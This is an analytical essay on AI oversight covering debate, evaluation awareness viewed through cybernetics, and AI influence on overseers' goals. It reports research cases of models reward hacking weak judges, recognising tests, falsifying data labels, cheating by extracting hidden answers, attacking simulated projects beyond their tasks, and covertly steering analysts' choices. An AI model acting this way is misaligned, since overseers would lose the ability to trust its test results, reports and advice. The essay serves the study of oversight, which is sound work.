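Combining judgements improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and took a vote after the debate, the groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if more confident people's votes counted for more. Discussing the question after reading the debate added nothing. Judgements in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though these were only 28% of the total. An organisation could accept those and send the rest to an expert.

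AI judges gained less from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which was not due to chance. By general benchmarks, the gap in ability between debater and judge was widest when the judges were people or small models. People gained from debate and the small models didn't, so a wide gap alone doesn't determine whether debate will help.

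Debate may still be safer than one-sided advice when the judge is an AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that two models judging claims about Covid-19 and climate became much less accurate when a confident consultant argued for the wrong side. Debates reduced their accuracy less, although the result could depend on who spoke first.

### Training against a weak judge

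The debaters in these two 2026 studies hadn't been trained to beat their judges, as they would be if developers used debate to train AI. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is like RLHF, but an AI does the rating. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge didn't have the correct answers and could solve about 67% of the problems itself.

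When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without debate and 74.7% with it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Two points is a small gain, but accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with debate. This matters more in practice, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

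The critic found a way to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also ruled out longer explanations that might have helped the judge. They think debate training will probably end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

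An even weaker judge was easier to exploit, but adding a turn in which the solver answered the critic made up for it. At its best, the solver was only about 8 points better than its judge at solving the problems, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the gap were 50 points.

### What the opponent supplies

In a debate, the critic supplies variety that the judge lacks. If a computation has a million steps, the critic contributes about 20 bits of selection by naming the faulty step, and the judge contributes the last bit by deciding whether the critic is right. This is supplementation in Ashby's sense. An AI that supplements the judge may make selections that serve its own purposes. Debate addresses this danger by rewarding a second AI for exposing the first, so neither AI needs good intentions.

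But the rewards favour honesty only if honest arguments are easier to make convincing than false ones. Irving and colleagues state the central claim behind debate as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in a given setting. If the honest side wins 58% of debates on one subject, training gradually favours honesty there, but if a prejudice shared by the judges lowers that figure to 45% on another subject, training favours lying. Good average results across many subjects could hide several where training favours lying.

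The evidence on this claim is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) partly supports it, but could not measure whether judges reached the right answers. Carro and colleagues found a problem when AI judges discussed a debate in panels of three. When the judges were copies of one model, outvoted judges who had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while outvoted judges who had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, which is a reason to avoid using copies of one model as a jury.

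*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when a debate establishes the right claim, the debaters' framing of true evidence can steer how the judge interprets it. For example, a reviewer may feel differently about an update after hearing that it fixes nine crashes in ten than after hearing that it leaves one in ten unfixed.

An opponent also can't supply knowledge it doesn't have. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, and Irving and colleagues' plan to train AIs against copies of themselves would do the same. If the model has never learned to recognise a certain kind of password leak, the solver may write one by accident and the critic won't object to it.

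## What changes when the overseer is part of what it observes?

An AI can notice that a task looks artificial and act differently as a result, unlike bath water, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is reading the thermometer. An overseer who tests an AI may therefore be observing its reaction to the test. Second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their observer, deals with situations like this, although its founders mostly had people and societies in mind.

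### From observed to observing systems

In 1967 the anthropologist Margaret Mead suggested that the new American Society for Cybernetics apply cybernetics to itself. Its members studied how organisations pursue goals and correct errors, so they could ask how well their own organisation did so. In 1974 von Foerster generalised her suggestion into a distinction between the cybernetics of observed systems and the cybernetics of observing systems. The first studies a thermostat, while the second also studies the engineer, including what the engineer can see, why the engineer chose to measure temperature, and how each adjustment changes the next reading.

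In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), Mick Ashby lists several competing definitions of the difference between first-order and second-order cybernetics. In one, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask contrasts the purpose of a model with the purpose of the person who makes it.

Pask also developed a theory of conversation, based partly on work with teaching machines. He held that a correct answer is poor evidence of understanding, because a pupil may have memorised it. In his "teachback" method, the pupil explains the topic to the teacher and shows how to work it out again. An overseer could ask an AI to explain a rule and apply it to a new case, which would reveal more about its understanding than a single scored answer would. But this wouldn't show that the AI follows the rule when nobody is asking about it.

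Ranulph Glanville, a British architect and cybernetician, took the argument further with the *black box*, the engineers' name for a device that people can study only through its inputs and outputs. Glanville argued that the observer constructs the black box by deciding what counts as an input and an output, then inventing a mechanism that would turn one into the other. If the mechanism predicts well, the observer keeps it, but a different mechanism might predict equally well. For example, an AI that has refused a thousand dangerous requests may be avoiding harm, or it may be avoiding phrases that led to low scores in training. The refusals fit both explanations, but the two predict different responses to a dangerous request phrased in unfamiliar words.

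### A tape of random numbers

W. Ross Ashby already held a modest version of this view in 1956. He describes a computer that uses a long tape of random numbers in its calculations (12/9). Its output is unpredictable to someone who can't see the tape, but someone with a copy can predict all of it. We can't say whether the machine is "really" random until we specify what the observer can see. Likewise, a language model's varying answers normally depend on random numbers that the user can't see, and an engineer who controls those numbers can largely reproduce the answers.

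He treats memory in the same way (6/21). A visitor sees a friend's dog cringe when a car passes, and can't explain it until the friend says that a car hit the dog six months ago. The visitor needs the past to explain the behaviour only because the relevant part of the dog's present state is hidden.

In a private journal entry from 1955, which Mick Ashby quotes, Ross Ashby suspected that he would end up looking at "the underside of my own cortex" because he had to study brains with a brain. Ross Ashby's book is more practical, treating the observer's position as a list of the variables the observer can see, which anyone can write down and extend.

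### Four machines or 256

Von Foerster distinguished trivial machines from non-trivial ones to show how much a hidden state matters. A *trivial machine* always gives the same output for the same input. With two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, 0 and 1, there are only four such machines. One always gives 0, another always gives 1, a third gives 0 for A and 1 for B, and the last does the reverse. Trying each input once identifies the machine.

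A *non-trivial machine* also has an internal state, which affects the output and can change with each input. Here is one with two states:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 |

If the machine starts in state 1, input A gives 0 no matter how often a tester repeats it. After a single B, A gives 1. A tester who tried A a thousand times and then B once would have seen A give 0 every time, and would wrongly expect it to give 0 again.

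Each of the table's four rows needs an output and a next state, which allows four combinations per row and 4⁴ = 256 tables in all. If the machine starts in state 1, 112 of these tables produce the same behaviour as one of the four trivial machines, because the machine never reaches the second state or because that state makes no difference to the output. The other 144 all produce different behaviour from one another.

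With k inputs, k outputs and k states, there are (k²)^(k²) possible tables. When k is 4, this is 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Without internal states, there would be only 256 machines with four inputs and four outputs.

Von Foerster concluded that outsiders can't in practice work out how a non-trivial machine operates from its behaviour, even though its construction fully determines what it does. He thought people were non-trivial and disliked attempts to make them trivial. He called trivialisation "a dangerous panacea when man applies it to himself" (quoted in Koering, 2023, *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*). He criticised school examinations, which he thought measured how predictable a pupil had become.

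### How far do the numbers matter?

A language model in conversation is a non-trivial machine, because everything said so far acts as its state. But a huge number of possible machines doesn't necessarily make one hard to identify. Choosing among 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tables takes 64 bits, and a test with four possible outputs supplies at most 2 bits. In theory, about 32 well-chosen tests could suffice, for the same reason that 243 yes-or-no questions can locate one atom in the universe.

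The first of two more serious obstacles is that a test can permanently change the machine. If input B moved a machine into state 2 for good, a tester who began with B would never learn what input A would have done at the start. Teachers and psychotherapists face this problem with every person they see, but AI developers can mostly avoid it by copying a model and starting each copy from the same point.

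The other obstacle is that the tester doesn't know how many states the machine has. A machine with enough states could give 0 a thousand times and then 1. For any series of tests, however long, some possible machine would pass every one and then behave differently on the next. Tests can therefore support a conclusion about an AI's rules only if combined with an assumption about what kind of machine it is.

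Such assumptions can be reasonable, because training doesn't pick a network at random from all possible tables, and similar requests usually get similar answers. This regularity is a constraint in Ross Ashby's sense, and it is why testing works as well as it does. Testing is least reliable when someone has deliberately built in an exception, such as a hidden fault that only one unusual input triggers.

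An AI's internal state is also open to inspection, unlike a pupil's. If a tester could read and set the state of a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four states, 16 trials would be enough to record its response to every input in every state. Nobody can yet read a large model's state that completely, but even a partial reading can distinguish between machines that have behaved identically in every test so far.

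### How often do models recognise tests?

The hidden state that matters most to an evaluator may be whether the model has recognised the evaluation. Researchers call the ability to recognise evaluations *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance.

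The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Assuming the models answer honestly, the scores measure how well they can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

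Another approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and count how often the model mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from two settings. The first is a set of tests for deception and sabotage run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The second is a simulation in which OpenAI had each model produce the next turn in 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another AI imitated the software tools' replies.

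| Model | Setting | Runs in which the model mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, next setting down | Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5, same setting | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

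The rate depends heavily on the setting. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned a test while doing its tasks, but notes that they may sometimes be aware of one without writing it down.

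Newer models seem to show more evaluation awareness. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card OpenAI published on 17 November 2026 reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. This prediction goes beyond the published rates, which are far from 100% even in Apollo's tests, though the true rates could be much higher if models recognize evaluations without saying so.

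Models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always express it. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

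A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The best evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activations. The paper cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that altering the part of a model's activations that represents being in a test changed how the model responded to harmful requests.

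Recognising a test may not change how a model behaves, however. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and others, who found that when reasoning models mention a test, it has little effect on what they do, and Nayan and others, who found that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently. How often a model recognises tests therefore doesn't prove whether its good behaviour is typical or put on for the test.

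Evaluators have to interpret their results without knowing whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to evaluation awareness. Apollo had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Although that rate is about two hundred times lower, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about GPT-6 Astra's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days with it.

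Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test corrects only part of the error if the model also recognises tests without saying so. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. In 1,000 tests, it recognises 800 and mentions this in 400. It misbehaves in 10% of the 200 it doesn't recognise, or 20 times, so the overall rate is 2%. Without the 400 runs that mention a test, the rate is 20 in 600, or 3.3%. This is still far below 10% because the model silently recognised the test in 400 of the remaining runs.

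The same example is mildly encouraging because 20 failures are plenty to show that something is wrong. A model would have to recognise nearly every test to hide a common fault, but it could hide a rare one much more easily.

OpenAI applied this remedy to its simulated coding work. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. In the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%. The models' remarks about tests therefore don't explain the improvement, though it could still be due to models recognising tests without saying so. OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly picked GPT-6 Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

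A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. The UK's AISI gave GPT-6 Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. The model attacked simulated software projects outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody would be harmed, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real projects.

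AISI doesn't yet know whether this is the explanation, but it notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then exceeded their instructions. A model that relaxes its standards in tests is dangerous if it can mistake real work for a test.

### What the tester contributes

All these figures depend on the setting, how the model interpreted it, and choices the tester made. Li and colleagues found that the wording of their questions could change whether a model seemed to recognise a test. GPT-5.4 almost never classed some test records as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but did so about nine times in ten when asked about their origin. Questions that suited one model could also lower another's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the difference between some of the models.

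The examples of real use also mattered. Every model that judged the sessions rated those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those produced by other models. A researcher who collected many Claude sessions would therefore get different scores from one who collected few, and the ranking of the models could change.

Measures of ability have a similar problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A task solved by cheating could count as a success, because the model found a way to pass, or as a failure, because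 it didn't do the work. The model's behaviour doesn't determine which is right, so METR has to decide what it wants to measure.

### Attitudes or methods?

Mick Ashby, who maintains the digital archive of Ross Ashby's work, thinks "observer" is the wrong word for someone in METR's position. A pure observer would neither react to anything nor remember it, like a person meditating with open eyes. Real observers have a purpose, and a name such as "modeller" or "auditor" makes it clear. The purpose also determines what the observer needs to look at. For example, a neurologist needs a far more detailed model of a pig's brain than a butcher does.

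He argues that von Foerster's definition was vague enough to cover almost any philosophical reflection, and that cybernetics split in 1974 into a science of regulated systems and a philosophy of cybernetics. He accepts that the distinction between observed and observing systems was useful, but thinks it has little left to contribute.

Koering's essay on AI illustrates the complaint that second-order cybernetics produces attitudes instead of methods. Koering asks people to reflect on the ethics of developing and using AI, and repeats von Foerster's advice to act so as to increase the number of choices. Such reflection may well help developers, but they can't use the advice to decide which of two models to release or how to test either one. Glanville's argument about the black box has the same limitation. He warns that more than one mechanism may fit the evidence, but finding the right one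 takes further experiments.

Mick Ashby's alternative is more concrete. A first-order regulator has a purpose, a model of the system, an observer that supplies the model with data, a way to make decisions, and a channel through which to act. A second-order regulator also has a model of itself. For example, the committee that sets American interest rates has to allow for the date of its next meeting as well as the state of the economy, because it can't correct a mistake before then. He relies on the good regulator theorem for more than it proves, since many good regulators need hardly any model. But an overseer that has to plan ahead needs to know its own limits, such as how many alarms it can investigate in a day.

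An overseer of AI also needs a model of what the AI can work out about the overseer, which his examples leave out. The interest-rate committee has this problem too, because banks try to guess its next decision and act in advance.

### Beyond ordinary experimental care

Experimenters have long known that people behave differently when someone is studying them. In medicine, the usual remedy is a blind trial, in which patients don't know whether they are getting the drug or a dummy pill. Most of the precautions AI evaluators take, such as making tests realistic and comparing them with real use, don't require second-order cybernetics.

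But a blind trial relies on patients not having studied earlier trials. AI models may have done the equivalent, because developers train them on public text that can include published tests and discussions of them. Developers also use test results to decide how to train the next model. Each round of testing can therefore affect what the next round measures, even if every test is well designed. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end.

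Second-order cybernetics is useful here because it treats the tester, the test and the model as one system with feedback, which draws attention to changes between experiments. The remedies are still ordinary. A developer can keep some tests private and never use their results to choose a training method. Evaluators can also measure how recognisable their tests are. Li and colleagues recommend publishing that measurement beside each safety result, so that readers can see which reassuring results came from tests the model could easily identify.

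## Can overseers set the goals if the AI changes what they want?

Testing can change the AI that a developer is trying to measure, and an AI can also change the people who oversee it. In his book, Ashby leaves out this second effect because he assumes that outside considerations have already fixed the goal (12/1). That assumption suits a thermostat, which can't persuade anyone to want a different temperature. But an AI that discusses its work with its overseer can affect what the overseer asks for next.

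### An arrow back to the controller

In Ashby's diagram of control (11/14), a controller, C, picks the target, and a regulator, R, has to obey. The main line runs:

C → R → T → E

The disturbance, D, also feeds into R and the table, T. In one of Ashby's exercises, C is to send 20 bits a second to the outcome, E, and disturbances would make E vary by 2 bits a second if R didn't counteract them. R therefore has to receive at least 20 bits a second from C and 2 from D, and pass 22 on to T.

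No arrow leads into C. If we add one from R, a perfect regulator can still achieve every target C sets, and none of those figures has to change. But some of the 20 bits may now come from R, so we can learn less from C's orders about what C would have wanted without R's influence.

Suppose the owner of a program wants 20 days of testing before each release, and the AI that manages releases favours five. They discuss the schedule every week, and each time the owner's target moves 5% of the remaining way towards the AI's. After n weeks, the target in days is:

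5 + 15 × 0.95ⁿ

It falls by less than a day in the first week, but after a year it is about six days. The AI has met the current target every week, so comparing outcomes with targets would show no error. Training on human ratings has the same weakness. If raters come to like whatever a model tends to write, its scores rise even though its work is no better.

The owner may have been right to change the target, because the AI may have shown that nearly every fault turns up within five days. We can't tell from the diagram whether the change was right, only that a perfect match between outcome and target is no longer enough.

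### Preferences that form along the way

The example gives the owner a clear preference at the start, which people often lack. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences by interacting with tools, institutions and one another, and do not only reveal preferences they already had. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. An overseer who approves an unfamiliar kind of AI work may therefore come to prefer it just because they approved it.

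Kanwal and Tran therefore treat a person's preferences as part of the system that the AI acts on. They propose five constraints on it:

- It should not set people's short-term wants against their long-term values.
- People should still endorse the result when they look back.
- Its influence on their preferences should stay within bounds.
- It should not add to their factual errors.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

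The third constraint comes closest to a measure of drift. It compares a person's preferences with the AI to what they would have been under some baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between expected preferences at time t with the AI and under the baseline

Δ(t) must always stay below one limit, and its total over time must stay below another. If the owner would otherwise have kept the target at 20 days, and the first limit is three days, the AI breaks that limit in the fifth week, when the target has moved by 3.4 days. People can notice this without deciding whether five days of testing is enough.

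The formula compares averages, so it can miss an AI's influence. If an AI were equally likely to push the owner three days up or three days down, the average would not change and Δ would be zero. The constraint on looking back judges events by the preferences the person has at the end, so an AI that had changed those preferences enough would pass. Kanwal and Tran mean the constraints to work together, so the limit on influence should prevent the worst of this. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance open. They suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, because a pupil whose preferences never changed would have learned little.

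A stricter rule would avoid having to pick a baseline, but it might allow the AI to do very little. Kanwal and Tran describe a criterion by Carroll and others under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets this standard, and in realistic cases it may be the only option that does.

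Koering derives an ethics from the same loop. People shape their surroundings, which shape them in turn, so if AI steers the surroundings, people may end up as what von Foerster called trivial machines, which respond predictably to each input. Koering cites the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff, who argued that people give up agency to algorithms for convenience and get caught up in the distinctions that the algorithms imply. For example, a release tool that offers a choice of five or seven days has already ruled out 20. Such a tool would conflict with both von Foerster's advice to increase the number of choices and Kanwal and Tran's last constraint. But an AI could satisfy both by leaving every choice open, and still make one of them far more likely.

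A more radical response is to stop treating the overseer's goals as fixed. Kanwal and Tran cite work that studies alignment as a process in which people and AI systems shape each other, though they find this work mostly descriptive. For instance, the AI has the fault records, and the owner knows that some customers are hospitals. If each explains what the other is missing, they might agree on five days for ordinary releases and 20 for hospitals, a plan that neither had at the start. On this view, alignment resembles translation, and people may have more to learn from the AI than it has to learn from them. Training a strong AI to follow a weak judge would then address the wrong problem.

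Mutual adjustment describes good collaboration well, but it requires that neither side deceives the other and that the owner can still refuse. Oversight exists largely to secure those two conditions, so mutual adjustment can't replace it.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

How much this matters depends on how far AI can persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

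| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

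The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false.

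In Ashby's terms, the experiment narrowed the channel from R back to C. An organisation could do the same by limiting how much an AI may write when it asks for approval. But the overseer also needs information from the AI, and a short message can leave out an important fact.

The participants knew the topic from the start, which may not be true when an AI influences its user in passing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the same ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

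Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world.

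### Fifty analysts and a coin

The reassuring result may not apply to overseers. People who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom mention economic policy, but overseers have to discuss the AI's work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested covert influence in that setting. They asked 50 professional analysts to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and to recommend whether to expand or end it.

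The analysts made four choices that each had two defensible answers. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

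The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. If they followed the agent equally often whichever way the coin landed, the coin supplied about 0.42 bits of each 1-bit decision. Both options stayed open, so counting the options available to the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence. Many analysts may have had no strong view to begin with, but the agent also swayed those who had already taken a side. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

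Another coin flip set which final recommendation the agent favoured, but its effect was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. The agent's leanings on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the steps that led to it. The prediction analysis was exploratory and used a small sample, and Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the four choices is large enough that neither limitation casts much doubt on it.

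Excluding the agent would also have done harm. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

### Can principles, reflection or delay fix the goal?

Much alignment research assumes that people can settle goals well enough to aim at them. Kanwal and Tran's survey of the field includes proposals to write principles into a constitution and to work out what people would want on reflection. Unlike a person in conversation, a written rule can't be flattered or worn down. The owner could put "20 days of testing" in company policy and require a month's wait before any change to it. Weekly chats with the AI would then have much less effect.

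The farming study shows that a written rule can fail when it leaves a key term undefined. The cooperative's board had decided in advance that the programme had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, but the rule didn't define productivity, and the agent helped to settle the definition. Most goals that people give an AI contain similarly undefined words. "Thoroughly tested" can be interpreted in far more ways than "20 days", and even "20 days" doesn't specify what the testers should do.

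Reflection can go wrong in a similar way if the AI supplied the arguments people reflect on. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An analyst who reconsidered might well have gone through the same arguments and reached the same conclusion.

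The evidence for delay is better. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Waiting a month might therefore remove more than half of a single conversation's influence. However, the opinions tested were about public policy, and nobody has run the same test on an overseer's standards.

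Waiting helps only if the conversations stop and the wait comes before the decision. The owner would have four more conversations in a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous than the control group, but they had already given the money. An overseer who approves a release and has doubts months later is in much the same position.

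### Learning or manipulation?

Good overseers sometimes change their goals in response to evidence, so the aim can't be to prevent all influence by the AI. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around that scrutiny by deceiving them.

Suppose an analyst in the farming study plans to use yield per hectare. The agent points out that farms on the programme may have spent more on fertiliser, so yield per unit of cost would be fairer, and the analyst switches. This looks like persuasion by Simon's definition, since the point is relevant, the analyst can check it, and nobody has lied.

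But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued for yield per hectare, and most analysts would have accepted that too, given the same data. An analyst may have learned something true about fertiliser, but their choice of measure depended on the coin. If someone has learned which option is better, their answer should depend on the facts about the options. A useful test is therefore whether they would still agree after hearing an equally good case for the other side.

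Disclosure is a second test. The analysts didn't know that the agent had orders to take a side, and some might have discounted its advice if they had known. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people about to talk with a chatbot saw a card that disclosed its persuasive intent and exact instructions. The card was estimated to reduce persuasion on all 60 policy issues, while a simple label did little. Even a general warning beforehand can offer some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

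The study's agent fails both tests, although each of its arguments was honest, because its assignment was hidden and it left out counterarguments. The disclosure test is the weaker of the two. People who learn that an adviser has an agenda may reject even its good arguments, so a loss of influence doesn't prove manipulation. The test also misses an AI that picked up its leaning in training, because it has no secret instructions to reveal. Its developer may not know about the leaning either, and if many teams use the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

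People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether an AI is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could shift belief substantially in either direction. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and came away trusting AI more. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories, and later corrections undid the promotion's effect on belief. Requiring accuracy is therefore a valuable safeguard against falsehoods, but it would not solve the problem with the farming agent, which was already accurate.

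### How an overseer could detect drift

The easiest measure is to record what the overseer thought before the AI gave an opinion. The owner could write down "20 days, because of the hospitals" and later compare the note with the decision. 凤凰网 reports two remedies from the farming study, which are to ask for the user's view first and to have the agent give the strongest case for both sides. A note doesn't make anyone immune to the AI's influence, as the analysts who switched sides show, but it makes the switch visible.

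An organisation could also copy the coin flip. On questions with two acceptable answers, A and B, it could randomly choose which one the AI recommends, having told staff that it sometimes does this. The influence is then:

share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

The effect in the farming study was 72 points. With 100 decisions in each group and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so a modest trial would easily detect an effect of that size. It could not reliably detect a 1-point shift like the one Velez and colleagues found. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 decisions in each group.

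Slow drift is easier to detect once it has built up. An overseer could judge the same 100 old cases every few months, without the AI's help and mixed in with new ones to make them harder to recognise. If the overseer approved 40 of them in January and 60 in December, the overseer's standard has moved, even if no single week's change was noticeable. Colleagues who don't work with the AI could judge the same cases, which would supply the baseline that Kanwal and Tran's formula needs. Their standards might change too, if the law changed, for example, so only a difference between their shift and the overseer's would suggest that the AI was responsible.

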